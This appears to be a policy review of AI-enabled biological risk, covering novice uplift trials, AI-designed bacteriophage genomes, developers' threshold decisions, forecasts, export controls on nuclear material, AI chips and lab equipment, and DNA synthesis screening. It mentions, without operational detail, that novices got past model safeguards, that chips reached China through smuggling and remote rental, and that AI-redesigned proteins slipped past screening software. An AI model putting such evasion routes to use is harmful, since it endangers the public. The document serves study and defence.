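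AI systems did well on written biology tests long before anyone had good evidence from a laboratory. The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), which asks about practical problems in virology experiments. The leading model at the time outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within the experts' own specialities. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer model, explains that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, so a high score does not mean that a model could take someone through an attack from start to finish. Scores from different developers may not be comparable, since that report, for example, omits the 172 of the 279 questions that require images.

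A model's test score does not show how much a novice can do with its help, so *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology questions and computer tasks. Some had several language models and others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The table gives average scores on four of the tests. The experts could use the internet but not AI.

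| Test | Novices with internet | Novices with AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | no figure |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | no figure |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' overall accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, a large gain of roughly three and a half times. The paper says AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them.

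Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models cannot explain why the laboratory trial found so little. The tasks, however, differed. A test question is written by an expert who has already identified the problem and described it in the right terms, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or know what to ask or whether the answer makes sense. Some of the work is also easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single chatbot. Mistakes can also do more damage in an experiment, where a wrong choice early on can waste all the work that follows, than on a test, where a wrong answer loses one point.

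The difference between computer and laboratory work only partly explains when AI helps, though. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI gave no advantage on Long-Form Virology, a long design problem done entirely on a computer. They suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for AI to find. The result is shaky because they accidentally omitted part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

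Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, found something similar with attack plans. They recruited 527 people with little relevant training, 139 of whom planned a biological attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties on a budget of $7,500. Some planned with the internet, some with an unreleased frontier model, and some without the model before using it to revise their plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Uplift was smallest for biology among the four kinds of weapon tested, and the researchers did not count it as material.

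To count, an improvement had to be statistically significant, equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and present in both new and revised plans. This demanding standard guards against false alarms but makes real uplift easier to miss. Even so, the studies fit a reasonably consistent pattern in which novices gain most from AI on well-defined questions, and much less on long projects where they have to work out the questions themselves. Systems that can manage long projects on their own could change this, and the studies so far have mostly tested people typing questions to a chatbot.

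### Whether inexperience protects anyone

Biologists disagree about how much laboratory work holds attackers back. Much of the argument is about *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn through practice.

In October 2026 the SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people rely on this barrier too much. They say that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic handling techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills. They also note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022 and that some 7,500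 students a year compete in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition.

The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult for beginners. But only nine of the 153 completed the core sequence, which suggests that doing several tasks in a row is still a serious obstacle, even when each can be learned. The numbers of graduates are also weak evidence of what a person can do alone, because most of those graduates had teachers.

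Another worry is that many people already have the skills to make a dangerous virus and do not need a chatbot to teach them. Esvelt, who co-founded SecureBio, argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that thousands of trained people could already make a virus from its published genome, and that the public is safe largely because nobody knows which viruses would start a new pandemic. If he is right, trials with novices test the wrong people, because an AI system that helped a trained biologist find a dangerous agent would matter more than one that taught a beginner to handle cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that people with some university training may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

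The virologist Angela Rasmussen criticizes this kind of reasoning in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026). She calls the "scenarios" popular in biosecurity "speculative historical fiction about pathogens" and says that, in her experience, people usually resort to them when they have no evidence. She also objects that outsiders imagine virology as reckless, when virologists work under rules set by their institutions and governments.

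Rasmussen has a point about evidence. No large attack has ever depended on AI, and Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own. But the rules she describes bind people who work in regulated laboratories and want to keep their jobs, and an attacker may not be one of them. Nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle the argument, which is to let people try to carry out an attack. Governments therefore have to decide using indirect evidence. They should give measured results, such as the trial's, more weight than stories about what might happen, although trained people remain largely untested.

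### Viruses designed with AI

The strongest evidence on design comes from bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. In September 2025, Samuel King and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute released a paper on complete bacteriophage genomes they designed with AI. The journal Science published it in late summer 2026.

They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, which are *genome language models*, trained to continue sequences of DNA much as a chatbot is trained to continue text. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life, according to *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026). The researchers used a well-studied bacteriophage called ΦX174 as a template and tested the most promising designs in the laboratory. *Как изкуственият интелект проектира 16 синтетични вируса* (Pogled.info) reports that 16 of the 285 designs tested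 produced working viruses, a success rate of 5.6%. Designs that differed more from the natural virus were more likely to fail.

This is a real advance. Scientists first built this virus from synthetic DNA in 2003, according to the Russian article *Собрать и объяснить* (2026) in Троицкий вариант — Наука, but they were copying a natural genome that already worked. King and colleagues made working viruses whose genomes did not exist before.

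ΦX174 is also about the easiest case anyone could have chosen. Its genome has 5,386 letters and codes for 11 proteins, and biologists have studied it since the 1950s. The genome of the bacterium it infects is roughly 850 times longer. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), the blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in bacteriophages, doubts that the new viruses should be called novel. The post compares the work to training a model on 15,000 poems that include 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, giving it the opening line and then admiring the poem it writes. On this view, the model mostly produced variations on something it had seen many times.

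Designing a human pathogen is much harder than designing a bacteriophage. A bacteriophage only has to infect bacteria in a dish, so researchers can quickly test hundreds of designs to find the few that work. A pandemic virus has to enter human cells, cope with the immune system and spread from person to person. Researchers can't test any of these abilities in a dish of bacteria, and they have no similarly quick way to find out whether a virus spreads among people. Igiogbe also distinguishes between producing a working design and understanding why it works. Someone who wanted a virus with particular dangerous properties would need some of that understanding, or a model reliable enough to replace it.

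The result still matters to governments because it gives them a baseline for judging later results. A presenter on RAND's podcast called it a "powerful warning sign" even though the viruses cannot infect humans. eukaryote doubts the claims but would still like this line of research to stop. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* adds that a fairly small model can do this kind of work if it has the right biological data. If so, a government cannot find every risky biological model just by looking for developers who use enormous amounts of computing power.

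### What developers say about their own models

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and decide for themselves whether a new model has crossed one, often using evidence that outsiders cannot see. The decision determines which safeguards the company's policy requires before release.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which could do far more damage. Anthropic had already put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did so partly because its own trials had shown that the model notably helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons.

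In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* went further, saying that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both can be true, because a model can be very useful to a skilled team working on known agents and still be unable to help it create a new kind of weapon. A reader who saw only that the model was below the threshold would underestimate the danger.

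OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" if it could give meaningful help to a novice, meaning someone with basic relevant training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI began treating models as High in biology in July 2025 as a precaution, saying it lacked definitive evidence that they met this definition. The February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex treats that model the same way. For these models, "High" therefore means that OpenAI could not rule out the danger, so the rating is weaker evidence of uplift than it sounds.

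Gupta and colleagues report that their unreleased model exceeded the threshold for radiological weapons, such as devices that spread radioactive material. According to their study, the developers then changed the training and the content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when they retested it. Such a system should work this way, although in this case the company tested its own fix.

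Companies' decisions are difficult to compare because the companies define novices differently, test different stages of an attack and require different amounts of evidence. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which no model report met a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Safeguards can also work less well in practice than a policy suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. The section on rules for AI developers covers what governments could require.

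### What forecasters expect

Researchers have little alternative to asking people to estimate the risk of real attacks from the results of tests and laboratory tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, did this in 2025 for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced general forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, deliberately or by accident.

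The table gives the median expert's answers. The last column assumes that the yearly risk stays the same for ten years.

| Situation | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI reaches certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| The same abilities, with strong safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 3.9% |

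Most of the experts expected AI to match such a team only after 2030, but tests in the spring of 2025 suggested that it already had. If so, the risk was already about 1.5% a year by the experts' own estimates.

They probably would not have. They gave their answers before the laboratory trial, and they may have assumed that a model with such a high score would also be very useful in the laboratory. Forecasters expected about 12% of the participants without AI and 27% of those with it to complete the trial's core tasks. Both figures were far too high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that general forecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the result, most forecasters only slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

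The institute also asked forecasters what it would mean if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They said the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. The earlier survey gave a larger increase, fivefold, for a set of abilities that included a high score on a written test. The questions and respondents differed, so the answers need not match exactly, but direct evidence of practical help should worry people more than a test score. The fivefold figure is therefore probably too high as an estimate of how much the known abilities of 2025 models added to the risk.

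The experts' estimate of how much safeguards would help may be more useful to a government than their estimate of the total danger. They disagreed about the size of the danger, but the median expert thought that two measures together would remove most of what AI adds. One is screening DNA orders, which would also stop some attackers who don't use AI.

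## Controlling scarce materials and machines: nuclear fuel, AI chips and laboratory equipment

Screening DNA orders, which the forecasters rated highly, is one form of an older method, controlling a chokepoint. A good chokepoint is an input that is scarce, so a government has few suppliers to watch; detectable, so people struggle to hide it; and hard to replace, so an attacker cannot switch to something else. A government can license the people who handle the input, count how much each has, and inspect their premises to check the count.

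### Nuclear material

Highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials for a nuclear bomb, meet these conditions well. Enriching uranium, or extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, takes expensive industrial equipment. Both materials are radioactive, which helps inspectors measure them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, rests on a bargain. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build any, kept access to nuclear power and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian programmes.

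Those inspections are necessary because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, as the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They quote an American official who wrote in 1967 that governments could often locate a nuclear plant on their own but usually could not tell what went on inside it.

The checks resemble a financial audit. A plant's operator reports how much material it held at the start and end of a period, and how much came in and went out. Inspectors take measurements and use seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. Measurement errors limit what the audit can detect. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms may be enough for a bomb. Inspectors have to rely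 on the seals and cameras to make up for that uncertainty.

Export controls add another barrier. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on a list of equipment and materials that they will export only under certain conditions.

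In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and later dismantled them. Controls on material are only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. Many countries that could have built one relied on American protection instead, and the United States pressed several of them, including South Korea and Taiwan, to stop trying. But the controls made a weapons programme slow, expensive and fairly visible, which gave other states time to apply that pressure.

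The system has also failed several times. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme. Inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, because they had mostly checked the material Iraq declared. A protocol agreed in 1997 gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a private network. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

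All of these failures involved governments. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear bomb, although Aum Shinrikyo wanted one. The scarcity of material has therefore been a better barrier against small groups than against determined states, and small groups are the main worry with biotechnology.

### Why AI chips are a chokepoint

Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power to train a leading AI model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people can move. Computing power comes from specialized chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from three companies.

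Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel saw this as a warning sign because much of the capacity was for Chinese companies.

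Chips are still a weaker chokepoint than plutonium. They emit no radiation, companies buy millions of them for ordinary purposes, and a developer can partly make up for worse chips by using more of them. However, chips go out of date within a few years, which helps the controls because a developer who depends on smuggling has to keep bringing in new ones.

### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

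The United States has used this chokepoint mainly against China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses these exports, says its controls are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. These controls do little to stop an individual from misusing a chatbot.

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips above set limits for processing power and for the speed at which they exchange data. Nvidia soon offered China versions with slower connections. A year later BIS replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance density, which is a chip's processing power relative to its size. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop companies from rerouting chips through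 them.

Later rules covered earlier steps in production. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. A banned company could still use a front to order chips from factories that make other companies' designs. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for these factories and for the firms that package and test chips.

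In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began judging each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions.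 Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China.

China then became the main obstacle. By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The Chinese government wanted companies to use domestic chips and was reportedly worried that the American ones had hidden vulnerabilities. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries came in August under China's own import licences. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related chips to Chinese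 customers in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express. In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them, without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China.

The dispute over these sales is partly about timing. Selling chips gives China more computing power now, and Democrats in Congress objected that this would help its military. Refusing to sell gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop replacements, which would eventually remove the chokepoint. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made a version of this second argument. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese analysts thought tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing power, and that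 demand for affordable AI services in China could speed up the move to domestic chips. The article cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips could help widen the gap between leading American and Chinese models through 2027. Controls may therefore give governments a few more years, which is useful if they have a plan for that time.

### Renting, smuggling and enforcement

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power abroad. A 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this included such rentals. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

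BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies based in China or another listed country, or companies whose parent is based there. Exporters need a licence if a data centre gives one of these companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading one job across several buildings.

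The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Its legal basis is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules, and had supported a bill to expand its authority. A company could use both facts to challenge the rule in court.

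Enforcement is another weakness. A New York Times investigation, carried in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, looked at sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that American officials suspected of passing chips to China. Nvidia says it had blocked sales to the company by the summer of 2025, but shipping records show that more than $800 million of equipment containing its chips went to Megaspeed over the next eight months. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on complying with trade rules. Megaspeed says it takes those rules extremely seriously and has cooperated with American inspections, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

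Taiwanese prosecutors have charged a group with using forklifts and shipping containers to move large Nvidia systems into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier argued that smuggling was implausible because AI servers are as tall as a wardrobe and as heavy as an elephant. Their size makes them easier to detect, but only if authorities are looking for them.

Nobody knows how many chips have got past export controls. The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips had reached China by the end of 2025. The upper figure is more than five times the lower one, a far wider margin than inspectors aim for when they account for plutonium. Pressure inside the licensing agency can also weaken controls. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200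 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster.

### Training-compute thresholds

Governments can also regulate the amount of computing a developer uses. A *training-compute threshold* places extra duties on the developer of any model whose training takes more than a set number of calculations. Some AI laws use such thresholds to define which developers they cover.

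A developer can estimate the number before training starts. For most language models it is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to adjust the model afterward. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 10^26 calculations.

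An H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that during a real training run. At that lower rate, a training run of 10^26 calculations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Few organizations can afford this, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. The developer has to plan the computing in advance, and a company that rents out the chips can see roughly how much its customer is using. A government can use the amount of computing to decide which models to examine first, though it does not show whether a model is dangerous.

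The November 2026 export rule instead limits the computing capacity available at one time. At the same 40% efficiency, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 calculations, but they could train a biological model much sooner. Evo 2, one of the genome models behind the AI-designed bacteriophages, has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. By the formula above, that took about 2 × 10^24 calculations, which 750 chips could complete in roughly twelve weeks. A general threshold of 10^26 is almost 50 times too high to cover Evo 2. A government that worries about biological design therefore needs a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data, or a different test.

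Training also takes less computing as methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years, and the 750 chips could train it in four months. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, to reproduce some abilities with less computing. Newer systems often improve by doing more calculations when they answer a question, and a limit on training does not count those calculations. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to examine many more models, most of them harmless.

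Publishing a model's weights weakens both thresholds and chip controls, because others can then use the model without training it, and running a model takes far less hardware than training one. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some advanced model weights, but it exempted published ones. The November 2026 rule removed that control, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Compute controls can therefore delay the first model with a dangerous ability and give a government time to test it, but they cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

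### Laboratory materials and equipment

Biotechnology uses few inputs as scarce as plutonium or advanced chips. The main international effort to control biological materials and equipment is an informal arrangement called the Australia Group. It began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, having obtained many of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Its members, more than 40 countries and the European Union, keep shared lists of items that need an export licence. The lists include dangerous pathogens and toxins, chemicals used to make weapons, and equipment such as fermenters and some machines that make DNA.

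The group has no treaty or inspectors, and each member decides under its own laws whether to grant a licence. Its controls make it harder for a state to build a large weapons programme with imported equipment, and intelligence agencies can be alerted to one by a pattern of suspicious orders. But China and Russia are not members, and export controls do not cover domestic sales. Fermenters are also used to make vaccines, insulin and beer, so tight restrictions on them would harm ordinary industry.

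Counting biological material works even less well. Nuclear accounting depends on a kilogram of plutonium staying a kilogram until someone moves or uses it, but living material grows. A bacterium that divides every half hour could in principle have more than 16 million descendants after twelve hours, so a loss too small to measure could still matter. Many pathogens also exist outside any inventory, in animals, patients or soil. Some viruses can be rebuilt from their genetic sequence, which people can copy like any other file. Licensing still makes someone responsible for each official collection, but an accurate inventory cannot show that nobody else has the organism.

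Unlicensed laboratories are another gap. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* describes one in California, run by Chinese nationals, that held infectious agents and laboratory mice without the required licences or safety oversight.

The United States adopted a different kind of control in the BIOSECURE Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The act bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern". It also bars them from hiring contractors that would use such equipment or services to do the work, as Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law In The United States* (2026) explains. One way a company can be listed as a company of concern is if the Defense Department names it as a Chinese military company.

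The act will take effect slowly. The White House budget office was due to publish its first list by 18 December 2026. According to Mondaq's *BIOSECURE And The Shift To Secure Biotech Supply Chains*, the restrictions begin only after the government updates its procurement rules in 2027 or 2028, and existing contracts can then continue for up to five years. Companies can also challenge the designations the act relies on. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) reports that the Chinese drug-services company WuXi AppTec won a court order in August 2026 forcing the Defense Department to remove it from the military list, though the department may list it again.

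BIOSECURE may protect genetic data and make American supply chains less dependent on China. It does little to stop a biological attack, because it controls what the government and its contractors buy, and an attacker is unlikely to be either. China also holds the strongest chokepoints in this industry. Mondaq's survey of the life sciences reports that China controls the raw or key starting materials for 94% of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, and 74% of heparin, which prevents blood clots. If China cut off those supplies in response to American restrictions, much of the harm would fall on patients.

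### Why states accept inspection of some technologies

Vaynman and Volpe offer a general explanation, based on two variables, for why inspections work for some technologies and not others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, judging by how a technology looks, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

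Inspectors need to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. If the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals unrelated military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", where checks strict enough to detect cheating would reveal more than states are willing to show.

| | Limited, specialized use | Widespread use |
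|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

It is hard to tell from outside whether a country's nuclear technology is for civilian or military use, but inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about the country's tanks or its car industry. That helps explain why so many states let them in. Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology since 1953 in what they call the "dead zone", where civilian and military uses are also hard to tell apart but inspections would reveal too much about a country's other activities. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance.

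Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, dividing some into separate periods to make 29 cases. They judged that 23 cases strongly supported it, one gave moderate support and five were neutral. The result is impressive, but they scored the cases themselves, and many of the scores require judgement. Vaynman and Volpe also give biological technology the same scores as chemical technology (low distinguishability, little military integration and a great deal of civilian use), yet only the chemical treaty has intrusive inspections, so some other difference must matter. One possible difference is that a chemical arsenal requires large stocks that do not reproduce, which inspectors can count.

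Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and agreements followed. Governments might be able to create a similar separation deliberately, for example by requiring the largest AI training runs to take place in registered data centres, so that a large run anywhere else would look suspicious.

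Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI through international agreements to fail, because inspectors would need to see inside systems that both armies and companies depend on. But they did not score AI as one of their cases, and they left out components such as microprocessors. Inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's code, which avoids part of the problem. However, the count does not show what the chips are doing, and finding out could expose secrets that states want to protect.

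Their alternative is to regulate what states do with such a technology instead of who has it. They admit that others could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for many cyberattacks but is a poor answer to an engineered pandemic.

In the table below, the figure for nuclear weapons is well established, and the other entries on capable actors are rough judgements.

| Technology | Scarce input | Detectability | Capable actors |
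|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Fairly high for material and large plants, but their purpose may be unclear without inspection | Nine states have weapons; no terrorist group is known to have built one |
| Chemical | Some key ingredients, many with civilian uses | Moderate; large stocks are bulky and inspectors can visit declared plants | Many industrial states; a few groups on a smaller scale, including Aum Shinrikyo |
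| Biological | Few; made-to-order DNA is the main candidate | Low; small amounts can grow and the equipment is ordinary | Unknown; Esvelt estimated that thousands of trained people could make a known virus |
| Cyber | Skilled people and knowledge of software flaws | Very low before an attack | Dozens of states and many criminal groups |
| Advanced AI | Advanced chips for training; much less for running a published model | High for the largest data centres, very low for copied models | A small number of companies can train leading models; far more people can run open ones |

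## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Made-to-order DNA comes closer to being a scarce input than anything else in biology. A customer sends a company a genetic sequence as text, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Laboratories use these molecules to develop vaccines, treatments and research methods, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* explains. *Synthesis screening* means checking the order and the customer who placed it before making the DNA.

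AI gives governments another reason to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A genome designed by an AI model is only a file until somebody synthesizes it, whereas a natural pathogen can be taken from a sick animal or a laboratory freezer.

### What happens to an order

DNA and its relative RNA are *nucleic acids*, chains of chemical units called nucleotides. Biologists write the four kinds of nucleotide as letters, so software can compare each stretch of an order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, much as a plagiarism checker compares an essay with existing texts. Good software also works out which proteins the DNA would code for, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.

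The software flags the order if it finds a *sequence of concern*, a stretch of genetic code linked to the danger of a pathogen or toxin. Deciding what belongs in that category is hard because dangerous organisms share much of their DNA with harmless relatives, and flagging all of it would delay a lot of ordinary research. Under the 2024 American definition, which OMB.report reproduces, a sequence counted only if its closest match belonged to an agent on a federal control list and no unregulated organism also had it. Suppliers could also exempt sequences that met this definition but posed no known risk, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025).

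Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when screening flags an order, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use. A vaccine developer may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so the supplier often has to judge the customer more than the DNA ordered. It then fills, delays or refuses the order.

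The supplier also keeps a record of orders, so if an engineered pathogen later caused an outbreak, investigators could check who had ordered matching DNA. Records can also reveal orders that look harmless separately but suspicious together. Customers sometimes pass material on to colleagues. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) therefore advises everyone in the chain to record transfers of sequences of concern, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from its preparedness office, ASPR.

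Most of the cost of screening comes from having people review flagged orders. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the broadcaster KPBS (2019) that genes kept getting cheaper while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed, because each ambiguous match takes up the time of a highly paid employee. As a made-up example, if a supplier receives a million orders a year, its software wrongly flags 1% of them, and each flag takes an hour to resolve, the reviews take 10,000 hours, or about six people working full time. There may be no attackers among the customers they investigate. A supplier can save money by making its software less sensitive or its checks more superficial, and outsiders would not easily notice.

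### Screening by resemblance and by function

Most screening checks whether an order resembles a known threat. AI-designed substitutes make this method less reliable because a protein's effect depends on its shape and chemistry, which quite different sequences can sometimes share.

Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested this weakness in a study that Science published in October 2025. They used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern and ran the resulting sequences through suppliers' screening software, and some got past it. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep* points out that the whole test took place on computers and that the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Before the paper appeared, screening companies released fixes that greatly improved detection but did not make it perfect.

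Encouragingly, researchers found the gap before anyone is known to have exploited it, and the companies responded quickly. But a fix helps only the suppliers that install it. The researchers also started from known proteins, so better software could recognize the redesigned versions by their resemblance to the originals. A harmful protein with no close known relative would be harder to catch.

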